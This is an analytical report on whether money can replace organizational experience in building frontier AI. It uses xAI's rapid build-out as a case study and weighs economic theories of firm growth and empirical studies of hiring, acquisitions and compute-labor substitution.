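# Whether capital can substitute for organizational depth in building frontier AI

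## What it would mean for money to replace organizational experience

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability available at a given date. The companies that build the strongest ones, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, developed that ability over years. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and released ChatGPT nearly seven years later. A very rich person or firm might hope to skip those years by buying chips and hiring contractors and experienced researchers all at once. Whether that can work depends on how far money can replace what an organization normally builds up slowly.

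The main case is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Within eighteen months it had filled a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 AI chips. By the end of March 2026 all eleven researchers who co-founded it with Musk had reportedly left, and in May it began renting computing power to Anthropic, a competitor. It has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026 and has since been renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI. This report uses the original name for simplicity.

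Statements from Musk and his companies support both sides of the question. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, names chip manufacturing, data centers and power generation as the key constraints on AI's growth. A rich buyer can pay for all three. Less than three months earlier, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He was hardly complaining about a lack of equipment, since SpaceX reported capital spending of $12.7 billion in its AI segment for 2025.

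### What training takes, and which parts have a price

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Musk has said that Grok 5, xAI's next model, has six trillion of them, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet. In pretraining, the first stage, developers split text into short pieces called tokens and have the model predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. The next stage is post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it competes with training for the same chips.

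A training cluster is many AI chips networked so that they can train one model together. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, counting only the parameters that are active for that token:

operations needed ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

operations delivered = chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips wait for data and for one another, and sit idle while engineers restart a run after a fault. If an experienced team gets 40% utilization from 100,000 chips and a new team gets 20%, the new team can match its output by buying roughly 100,000 more chips, though a larger cluster is also harder to keep busy. In this case, money replaces skill at a known price. Buying more chips doesn't help a team that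 has chosen a poor mix of data or has a bug it can't find, because they would only train the same bad model sooner.

Chips have the clearest price of any input. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips, including storage and networking, or about $3,800 per chip per month. An entrant with enough money can therefore rent a cluster instead of building one, if someone is willing to rent one out. Electricity can also be bought, but clusters use it on the scale of heavy industry, and a buyer may wait a long time for a grid connection. Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (2024) that officials at the Memphis utility expected xAI's first cluster to draw as much as 150 megawatts.

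Money can buy some kinds of data more easily than others. Anyone can collect public web text, and contractors will write and grade examples for a fee. Other data is available only to a buyer of the company that holds it. xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and with it about 350 million posts a day. SpaceX gave a similar reason for its interest in Cursor, which makes a coding tool, saying that records of how programmers prompt, correct and revise are useful training material. What a leading laboratory has learned from its own users and past training runs is rarely for sale.

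Large laboratories write much of their own training software, although good open-source versions are free, and this takes time even when money is plentiful. 新智元 reported in December 2026, more than three years after xAI's founding, that the company had spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training, reinforcement learning and inference from scratch in C and C++.

Before committing a cluster for months, a team trains many small models, changing one thing at a time, and tries to predict which changes will still help at full size. Money buys the computing time for these experiments but not the results that other laboratories already have, least of all the negative ones, which companies seldom publish and which a team could use to avoid repeating failed experiments.

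Even a well-planned training run can fail. The loss may stop falling or jump because of a faulty chip, a software error, a bad batch of data or a setting that was harmless in the small models. These problems look similar, and few people can quickly tell them apart. A company can hire those people from a rival by paying them enough, but they may have relied on colleagues and tools they left behind.

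### Organizational depth

Organizational depth is what a laboratory has accumulated beyond money and equipment: teams used to working together, unwritten know-how, internal tools, data, and tested procedures.

These parts differ in whether and how they can leave a company. Tools and data belong to the company and stay when people leave, although a tool that no remaining employee understands quickly becomes much less useful. Tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, leaves with them. For example, an engineer who looks at a loss curve and suspects the data rather than the chips may be right nine times in ten without being able to state the rule. A team's way of working together (who checks whose work, whose doubts are enough to stop a run) belongs to no single member, so a rival that hires three of its ten people does not acquire 30% of it. Tested procedures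 are partly transferable. A laboratory can write down when to abandon a run and go back to a saved copy, or which checks a model must pass before release, but the document will usually omit the failures that led to those rules.

An entrant can use money to address a lack of organizational depth in three ways, and "replace" describes some of them better than others. It can buy depth by hiring individuals or through an acqui-hire, which means buying or licensing a company mainly to obtain its staff. This moves depth from one owner to another, and it works only while someone is willing to sell. An entrant can also make up for missing depth by buying more of something else, as the team that doubled its cluster did, and this is substitution in the strict sense. Finally, it can copy another laboratory's models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Musk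 said in court in April 2026 that xAI had partly used distillation on OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation saves an entrant a great deal of work that another laboratory has already done, but it is a poor way to overtake the leader because it depends on having the leader's models to copy.

### Three tests of success

"Building frontier AI" can mean three different achievements, and an entrant may manage one without the others.

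The easiest test for a rich latecomer is to reach a fixed level of capability, such as that of the best model on sale in January 2025, with no deadline. It ought to pass, because this takes less money and less skill every year as chips improve, researchers publish methods and engineers change employers.

Matching the best models at one moment is harder, since the leaders keep improving while the entrant catches up. Success would be good evidence that capital can shorten the time needed, though it could also come from a single good run or a strong result on one kind of test. SpaceX claims that Grok reached frontier-level performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, within two years of its first model release, and that other leading developers took longer. This claim conflates matching the leaders with reaching a fixed level. Counting from each company's first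 release favors late starters, because they begin with everything others have already shown to be possible. One would expect a late starter to be faster by this measure even if money gave it no special advantage.

Keeping up with the best models as they improve is the hardest part, and organizational depth would be expected to matter most here. A laboratory has to produce one competitive model after another, each depending on lessons from the last, while its people come and go. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. According to 新智元, a user asked Musk on 10 November whether the interim Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and he said it could not. He thought Grok 5 probably would, perhaps two or three months later. An owner's admission that his model is behind deserves more weight than a boast, though this one covers only a single model at a particular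 time.

Which test matters depends on who is asking. An investor cares whether a company can keep up with its rivals, because customers can switch to a better model. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities may care only whether the company can reach a fixed level of capability, since a model that can do serious harm is still dangerous after a rival builds a better one.

Whether money can replace organizational experience matters for AI governance. Suppose governments agreed to restrict frontier AI by capping the size of training runs or licensing the companies allowed to attempt them. Enforcement would depend partly on whether a rich outsider could quickly assemble a competitor, and whether anyone would notice. If organizational depth is indispensable, few people could help such an outsider, and most of them work at known companies. If capital is nearly enough, inspectors would have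 to track chips, power and buildings anywhere that someone with enough money could put them.

A restriction that held back the licensed laboratories would also slow or stop improvement in the best permitted model. An outsider that could never have kept pace in open competition would then only need to reach a fixed or slowly rising level. Laboratories that shrank under the rules would let experienced people go, and the outsider could hire them. But the outsider might find it harder to buy chips, read about methods and distill leading models. xAI faced none of those obstacles, and Musk announced its Memphis cluster in a public post, so the case is much better evidence of how fast an outsider can build than of whether it could build in secret.

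### xAI in dates

- March 2023: Musk founds xAI with eleven researchers. The public announcement comes in July, and some accounts date the company from then.
- November 2023: xAI releases Grok-1, its first model.
- September 2024: Colossus 1, the first Memphis data center, is online with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips after a reported 122 days, by Hetzner's account.
- February 2025: xAI releases Grok 3.
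- July 2025: xAI releases Grok 4.
- February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- March 2026: the last two of the eleven co-founders leave, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).
- May 2026: SpaceX agrees to rent Anthropic capacity at Colossus 1 and at Colossus 2, its larger successor near the Tennessee–Mississippi line. Google also becomes a customer that year, as Udinmwen reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).
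- August 2026: SpaceX completes its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Musk tells Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit has fallen behind competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.
- September 2026: Grok 4.7 comes out, as Deutscher reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).
- December 2026: Grok 4.8 is still in beta testing and Grok 5 remains unreleased.

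### The evidence and its main weakness

Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Economists and management scholars have theories about how fast a firm can grow, most of which predate the AI industry. Statistical studies of hired experts, acquired teams and rushed projects cover many cases, but in other industries. Construction records establish dates and quantities of equipment, but not whether anyone used it well. Model test scores compare the products directly, though developers can tune a model to a test. Staff and financial records date the departures and the spending, but only as far as a company chooses to disclose them. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* notes that SpaceX's June prospectus did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left. Other evidence comes from comparisons with other rich entrants and from what outsiders could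 see of the building work and the spending.

All the evidence from AI itself is limited because very few organizations without prior experience have tried to buy their way to the frontier, and the largest attempt, xAI, has an unusual owner. Musk was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes in SpaceX after its share sale, so xAI's strategy is largely one person's. Hetzner reported that xAI got a head start by taking AI chips already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. Engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets later helped rewrite xAI's training software. Some of what looks like the effect of capital therefore came from the organizational depth of Musk's other companies. xAI's record may also understate what capital can do, if the co-founders left because of how Musk manages people and would have stayed with a different owner who had the same budget.

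## What theories of firm growth predict

Scholars were arguing about whether a company can buy experience decades before anyone built an AI data center. Most of them had manufacturers in mind, and one had managed a large software project at IBM, so their theories need some adapting to apply to AI. They all accept that money helps, but they disagree about when it stops helping. A little arithmetic makes that disagreement clearer.

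### More capital, same depth

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. In the constant-elasticity production function, output Y depends on capital K (here chips, power and buildings) and on a second input, here organizational depth D:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The halves give capital and depth equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose a new laboratory starts with one unit of each input, which yields one unit of output, and then buys more capital while its depth stays at 1.

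| Capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to 2K/(K + 1), which approaches but never reaches 2 as K grows. There is no upper limit when the elasticity is 2.

Suppose this laboratory has an established rival with three units each of capital and depth, and therefore an output of 3. If the elasticity is 2, the newcomer can match the rival's output with about six units of capital, twice what the rival has. If the elasticity is 0.5, no amount of capital is enough, and the newcomer would have to raise its depth. With ten units of capital, doubling its depth to 2 would raise its output to 3.3.

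These parameters are illustrative. Nobody has a unit for organizational depth, and economists have estimated elasticities mostly in other industries. The ceiling also depends a good deal on the exact elasticity. At 0.8, still below one, it is 16, so high that a newcomer might never notice it. A single elasticity is surely too simple for a laboratory, because extra chips make up quite well for poor utilization but can't make up for an undiscovered bug.

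### Building depth in a hurry

A company with money will try to build organizational depth too, but Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) gives the classic reason to expect this to go slowly. She argued that a firm's existing managers limit how much it can expand in a given period. Planning an expansion takes people who know the firm and one another, and they learn this only by working there. New managers arrive without that knowledge and take up the time of those who have it. Once they have settled in, the firm has more capable managers and can grow again, so the limit is on how fast it grows rather than how large it eventually becomes. If each experienced manager can bring on one newcomer a year, ten managers can become at most eighty after three years, whatever the budget.

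Penrose also separated resources from the services a firm gets out of them. A hundred thousand chips are a resource, and useful training runs are the service. On this view, a rich new laboratory will tend to acquire equipment faster than its few experienced people can find good uses for it. Kor and Mahoney (2004) read Penrose as holding that there is an optimal rate of profitable growth, which would make it questionable to build a cluster as fast as possible.

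Penrose's argument is about managers, but know-how in general may be hard to build quickly. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending is the flow from the tap. A company can open the tap immediately, but the level takes time to rise, and some of the water leaks away as knowledge goes out of date. Latecomers can't buy some assets, such as a reputation for quality or the ability to do good research, because there is no market for them.

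They call the penalty for hurrying time compression diseconomies. Spending twice as much for half as long, they argue, adds less to a company's know-how than the slower program would. One can put numbers on this by supposing that know-how grows each year by the spending rate raised to the power 0.7:

know-how = years × (spending per year)^0.7

To build the same stock in half the time, a company must double its yearly gain, which means multiplying its spending rate by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. It spends at that rate for half as long, so the total cost rises by about 35%. Building the stock in a quarter of the time takes 7.2 times the original spending rate and costs about 81% more in total than the original plan.

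These parameters are again illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the time would multiply the total cost by five, and quartering it would multiply the cost by 25. But if 0.7 is roughly right, this theory is rather encouraging for the very rich, because an 81% surcharge is well worth paying for someone who would otherwise arrive years late.

Dierickx and Cool describe other obstacles that are harder for a newcomer to overcome because a larger budget helps less. A firm that already knows a lot often learns more from its next project than a newcomer would. One kind of asset may depend on another. For example, a laboratory with few users gets few complaints to show it what to fix. And a successful firm may not fully understand which of its habits matter, in which case an imitator can't know what to copy.

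Some steps may also be impossible to shorten. If a team needs to finish three four-month training runs in sequence, because each depends on lessons from the last, it needs a year. The smooth formula above leaves out such steps, and it seems that even an entrant in a hurry would have to wait for them to finish.

### Hiring people who already know how

A newcomer can also recruit people who learned their trade elsewhere, but this may help less than expected. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, which they call absorptive capacity, depends on what the firm already knows. Similarly, they note that students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

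A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities. Someone has to notice a useful result, and colleagues have to understand it well enough to act on it. Employees also need to know who can help with which problem. Cohen and Levinthal think a firm can buy this capacity only up to a point, whether by hiring, paying consultants or acquiring another company, because the most important part is often specific to one firm and people learn it only by working there.

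They also describe lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge new developments. It then sees no reason to start again, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. A new AI laboratory with experienced founders starts out able to judge the field. But if those founders leave before others have learned to judge it as they did, the laboratory's absorptive capacity can fall even as it adds chips.

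Hiring in bulk brings a further problem, which Fred Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) after managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. He pointed out that a project's cost is proportional to the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress is not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without talking to one another, as in picking cotton.

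Brooks gives the example of three people with four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first month's work takes them two months, so the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, the project loses three person-months, one from the trainer and two from the trainees. The team must also divide the work again and test for longer. Brooks estimates that the project finishes as late as it would have with the original three. He concludes that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is known as Brooks's law.

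Communication also becomes harder as a firm grows. If everyone in a group of n people must coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 links. A group of 12 has 66 links and a group of 1,200 has 719,400, so a hundredfold increase in staff produces 10,900 times as many links.

Companies don't normally need everyone to talk to everyone. In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a chapter he added in 1995, Brooks noted that the purpose of organization is to reduce the communication people need. He also reversed his earlier opposition to the computer scientist David Parnas's proposal that programmers see only how other parts of a system connect to their own, not how those parts work inside. Dividing 1,200 people into a hundred teams of twelve, with one member of each team dealing with the other teams, cuts the number of links from 719,400 to 11,550. Someone still has to know where to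 draw the boundaries, which a laboratory learns partly from its mistakes. The link count is therefore a better reason to avoid hiring 1,200 people in a rush than to avoid ever employing that many.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Part of what new colleagues need to learn isn't written down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who coined the term "tacit knowledge", observed that people know more than they can tell.

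The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied tacit knowledge in the design of nuclear weapons, where basic physics might seem to settle everything. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) gives the longer account of their work, which included interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The physicists who planned the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected a small job, and one early plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had taken on extra work, but largely because practical matters that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

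Later atomic bomb programs had a description to work from but were still slow. The Soviet Union received a detailed account of the American design from a spy in 1945 and set out to copy it. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, this took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq later bought much of its equipment abroad and then needed time to learn to run it.

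The parallel with AI is suggestive but limited. The Soviet program also had to produce its materials in a country devastated by war, so tacit knowledge explains only some of the four years. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model within days. If the parallel holds, though, a rich entrant that obtains a rival's papers, or even its code, will still spend a long time rediscovering what the rival's staff never wrote down.

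### The case for the late entrant

The same nuclear history also supports the opposing view well. Los Alamos took in its first recruits in the spring of 1943, when nobody had built an atomic bomb, and its first bomb exploded in July 1945. A government that spent freely and hired some of the best physicists alive therefore created the organizational depth it needed in little more than two years. The countries that followed were slow, but several of them succeeded, which is enough if the goal is to reach a fixed level of capability.

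MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate the importance of tacit knowledge: newcomers can learn from earlier programs how hard the task is, people can learn relevant skills in neighboring industries, and there may be simpler routes to a crude result. All three seem to apply to AI. An entrant in 2023 knew that large language models worked and sold, could recruit engineers who had run large computing systems for other purposes, and might settle for a model somewhat worse than the best.

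Publication makes this easier. The US weapons laboratory at Livermore once asked whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified material. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the three young physicists who tried. They only had to produce a design, and they could send written test requests to experienced weapons designers, so they didn't rely on unclassified material alone. An AI entrant has fewer restrictions. It can read published methods, run open-source software, and try another experiment the day after one fails.

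Published results also help an entrant avoid a pioneer's failures, even those that were never reported. Suppose a pioneer tried ten ideas at $50 million each and one worked. A follower who reads which one worked spends $50 million instead of $500 million. Cohen and Levinthal themselves cite the view that most innovations come from borrowing, and they add that where outside knowledge is easy to learn, a firm's own research does little for its ability to absorb it. An important point of disagreement is therefore how easily a newcomer can learn from AI papers. Both sides can find support in the papers, which explain the general designs of models well but have become less informative about data and training details.

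The theories about hiring also fit a new laboratory less well than they first appear to. Cohen and Levinthal worry about fitting recruits into an existing firm with its own routines and particular needs. A new laboratory has few routines to learn, and its recruits can bring the ones they used before. Colleagues who move together also keep some of their working relationships. Brooks's law, which Brooks said was "oversimplifying outrageously," is about adding people to late projects, so it doesn't apply to a company that assembles its team before it starts.

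Rival laboratories can also buy the same Nvidia chips, so an engineer who has learned to operate them at one company has much less to relearn at the next. Server makers and network suppliers have installed clusters for many customers, and they sell that experience along with the hardware, as they did in Memphis. This know-how may be tacit, but the buyer only has to hire the firm whose employees have it.

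The obsolescence of know-how may help newcomers most. Suppose a leading laboratory's know-how has stopped rising because each year's learning only replaces what becomes obsolete, and an entrant starts with nothing but learns as much each year. If a tenth of all know-how becomes obsolete each year, the entrant has only 27% of the leader's stock after three years. If half becomes obsolete each year, it has 88%. This illustrates Dierickx and Cool's argument that a leader finds it extremely hard to stay ahead where know-how decays fast and is expensive to build quickly. They make an exception for a leader that can replenish its know-how more cheaply than its rivals can. An AI laboratory with many users and good internal tools may well be such a leader.

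A newcomer can sometimes compete without matching what an incumbent has built. Xerox had a large repair network that rivals would have struggled to reproduce, but the network lost much of its value when Canon designed copiers that needed much less servicing. AI coding tools could similarly reduce the advantage a lab gets from its accumulated training software and the people who maintain it. To the extent that these tools can write and debug such software, an entrant can pay for work that used to take an experienced team years.

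Finally, much of this literature tries to explain lasting profit rather than the ability to build. Dierickx and Cool were answering Jay Barney, a management scholar who had argued that competing buyers bid up the price of a valuable resource until it roughly matches what the resource is worth. In *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, Barney (1989) replied that the same reasoning applies to know-how a firm accumulates itself, since that has a cost too. A company that overpays for researchers may earn nothing from them and still get a frontier model. An owner who cares more about having the model than about the return, as a government might, can ignore most of these arguments about profit.

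### Observations that would favor each side

All these theories risk explaining any outcome after the fact. If a rich entrant fails, their proponents can say it lacked depth, and if it succeeds, they can say it must have acquired depth through hiring. Researchers can avoid this by measuring depth before they look at the results, for example by counting how many members of a team have already completed a large training run together.

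Given such a measure, the most useful comparison would be between laboratories of different ages that use the same amount of computing for training at about the same time. If the younger laboratory's models are regularly worse, depth matters and capital hasn't replaced it. If the younger laboratory needs two or three times as much computing to keep up, capital is replacing depth, but at extra expense, as in the example with an elasticity of 2. If quality depends on computing power and not on the laboratory's age, organizational depth matters much less than Penrose or Brooks would suggest.

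Total chip counts are a poor proxy for that comparison, because a company may be using most of its chips to serve customers. If chips sat idle because the company lacked good experiments to run, that would support Penrose's theory. Rented-out chips are harder to interpret, since the company may simply have received a good offer.

One strong model is weak evidence that capital can substitute for depth. Dierickx and Cool compare research in some industries to playing slot machines whose odds depend on what each firm already knows, and a player with poor odds sometimes wins. Several competitive models in a row would be much better evidence for capital, especially if the people who built the first had left before the last was built. Evidence for depth would include a series of models that falls further behind while spending rises, or schedules that slip after each large round of hiring. How fast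 a firm builds data centers is hardly evidence for either side, because people who believe in depth already accept that money can buy a building full of chips.

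## Studies of hired experts, acquired teams and rushed projects

### Stars who change employers

AI laboratories don't publish ratings of their researchers, so outsiders can't easily measure how much of a researcher's ability survives a move to a competitor. Wall Street's security analysts, who research companies and advise on their shares, are easier to study because the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks them by polling the investors who use their work. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) followed star analysts who changed banks. The data cover 1988 to 1996, according to an earlier version with the same title (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004).

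On average, a star analyst's performance fell immediately after the move and stayed lower for at least five years. Analysts who joined a firm with weaker capabilities did worst, while those who joined an equally capable firm did poorly for two years. Those who moved to a better firm showed no significant decline. Stars who moved alone had some of the largest drops, while those who brought teammates showed no significant decline, either immediately or later.

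A new AI laboratory usually has worse tools and data than the one its recruits are leaving, so a researcher who joins it alone is making the kind of move that went worst for analysts. For a researcher who lacked computing time, though, a laboratory with far more chips per researcher might still be the better firm. Founders who have worked together before are in a stronger position than either researcher.

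Analysts didn't move at random. A bank may be more willing to let a star go if it suspects the star's best years are over, and stars who can persuade a whole team to follow them may be more capable than those who can't. The finding of "no significant decline" among analysts who moved with their teams may also only reflect a sample too small to detect a modest decline. The performance gap between solo and team moves therefore probably overstates what an entrant would gain by hiring three more people from the same group. Analysts may also have lost some votes because clients stayed with the old bank, which has no close parallel in training a model.

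Cardiac surgeons offer a cleaner comparison because they tend to operate at several hospitals in the same year (Hiller, 2024, *The Surgeon Shuffle*), so researchers can compare one surgeon's results in different places. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) found that a surgeon's patients at a hospital were less likely to die the more operations the surgeon had recently done there. Operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. If skill were fully portable, practice anywhere should have helped. Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons benefit from knowing a particular hospital's staff and equipment.

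A surgeon may treat different kinds of patients at different hospitals, and adjusting for recorded health risks only partly corrects for this. These surgeons also divided their time between hospitals, whereas a permanent recruit at an AI laboratory gets to know the organization within months. The finding probably applies better to contractors and part-time advisers, whom an entrant in a hurry is likely to use.

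*Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* isolates the effect of working together in bypass surgery and a less invasive way of opening blocked arteries. About 5% or 6% of elderly US patients die within 30 days of these procedures. When the doctor performing the procedure and the physicians caring for the patient had one standard deviation more shared experience, the death rate was 10% to 14% lower, or 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on a rate of 5%. That matters to patients, but a team of capable strangers still achieved most of what an established team could. A laboratory with a handicap of that size could plausibly make up for it in any one model with more computing power, though it would have to keep paying for the extra computing.

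### Teams that come with a company

Since analysts did better when colleagues moved with them, an entrant might prefer to buy a whole company. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US Census records to compare people who joined a firm when it bought their high-tech start-up with the firm's regular hires. In Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*, Kim says the sample covered 230,000 acquired workers, 1.6 million regular hires and 3,700 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011.

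Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why* that 33% of acquired workers left in their first year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. The difference is larger for whole teams. If the members of a ten-person team decide independently, the chance that all ten are still there after a year is about 2% at the acquired workers' rate and 28% at the regular hires' rate. Colleagues don't decide independently, though, and if they tend to stay or leave together, it is more likely both that all ten stay and that all ten leave.

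Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike regular hires, don't choose their new employer. If that is right, the figure is too pessimistic for many AI deals, in which the buyer wants particular researchers and negotiates with each of them. These researchers can choose whether to join, and they often get a large payment that depends on staying, but they also have more outside offers than the average start-up employee did in 2005. Kim's published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), also notes that acquired workers may fit well with the assets that came with them. A buyer that keeps the old team's tools and projects running might therefore retain more people than one that breaks the company up.

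When acquired employees leave, the buyer loses their work and may also have to compete with them. Kim gives the example of Hybritech, a biotechnology company that the drug maker Eli Lilly bought. Its former staff went on to companies such as Amylin and IDEC, which became Lilly's competitors.

The Census figures measure departures, not the quality of anyone's work. Some of those who left were surely people the buyer didn't need, such as duplicate accounting staff. Two thirds of acquired workers stayed through the first year, which might be long enough to finish one good model, if not to keep up with the leaders for years.

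### Projects in a hurry

Evidence from the oil and gas industry mostly contradicts Dierickx and Cool's claim that haste is expensive. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated how the cost of an investment changed with the time it took, using 459 projects around the world from 1997 to 2010. They found that finishing a month earlier would have saved a firm an average of $6.3 million per project. Only 12% of the projects were already moving so fast that going faster would have raised their cost.

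This finding is compatible with the theory. Building slowly is expensive because a half-built plant ties up money and managers while it earns nothing, and rushing adds the expense of overtime, mistakes and crews waiting for parts. Total cost is lowest at some speed in between, and the estimates imply that 88% of these projects were slower than that. Time compression diseconomies would begin only above that speed, which an owner determined to build a cluster in a few months could well exceed.

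Firms with more management experience, higher research spending and greater size were better at saving time at low cost. This is only a correlation, but it fits Penrose's account quite well, since the firms that gained most from speed already knew how to build.

How far the oil and gas results apply to AI depends on what the entrant is rushing. An oil or gas installation resembles a data center fairly closely. Both need permits, heavy equipment and contractors who have done similar work before, and engineers can see at any time how much is finished. Research progress can't be measured this way. A laboratory that tries to learn in one year what took a rival three may not discover until its next big training run that it learned the wrong things. The results are therefore good evidence that a rich entrant can put up buildings quickly without ruinous waste, but weak evidence about whether it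 can accumulate know-how at the same pace.

### Computing power and research labor

For AI itself, one study has tried to measure directly how well money spent on computing replaces people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research computing and research labor to find out whether AI systems that automate research would soon run short of computing power. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

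Their method relies on prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If a laboratory can easily replace one with the other, it should respond by using a lot more computing per employee. In the simpler version,

ln(research computing / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

The estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with about 2.6% more computing per employee. On this estimate, computing and labor are strong substitutes.

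The second version counts experiments instead of arithmetic operations. A technique that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need some experiments close to full size, and full size keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu divide a laboratory's research computing by the computing it uses to train its models, which gives a rough number of near-frontier experiments. Their estimate of σ is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which neither input can replace the other.

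The same history can support both answers. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay the same, computing falls to a tenth of its old price, and a laboratory's research computing and the size of its largest model both grow a hundredfold. The first method gives a σ of 2, because a tenfold change in relative price led to a hundredfold change in the mix of inputs. The second method gives a σ of 0. Each near-frontier experiment now needs a hundred times the operations at a tenth of the price, so it is ten times as expensive, but the laboratory still runs the same number of experiments with the same staff.

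The better method depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a careful team can learn most of what it needs from models a thousandth of full size, raw computing power is the right measure, and an entrant can make a lot of progress by buying more of it. If many ideas can only be tested near full size, the entrant needs a huge cluster just to run as many tests as its rivals, and it still needs people who can choose good ideas to test.

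The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training computing on both sides of the second regression, so σ is determined only by how headcount moved with prices.

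The ratio also looks doubtful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would leave both values of σ unchanged if it were the same proportion every year, but not if the ratio drifted over the decade.

The first estimate drops from 2.58 to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below one and the other two estimates are above it. The difference matters little for a rich entrant, because in the equal-weights formula for capital and depth, an elasticity of 0.89 limits output to roughly 300 times its starting level.

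The regression also measures "labor" as total headcount, including people in sales and operations, so it counts five hundred strangers the same as five hundred people who have trained four models together. It provides some evidence about whether chips replace staff, but hardly any about whether they replace organizational depth.

Two papers from 2026 address the question, but neither produces a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They would like a laboratory to give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. Because that is expensive, they suggest using AI in place of the human staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes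 an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks from an existing economic model, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The whole range is below one, but it comes mostly from assumptions about the wider economy.

### AI agents as labor that money can rent

So far, research labor has meant people, who are scarce and may resign. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, cannot resign, and a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. The established laboratories have noticed this too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

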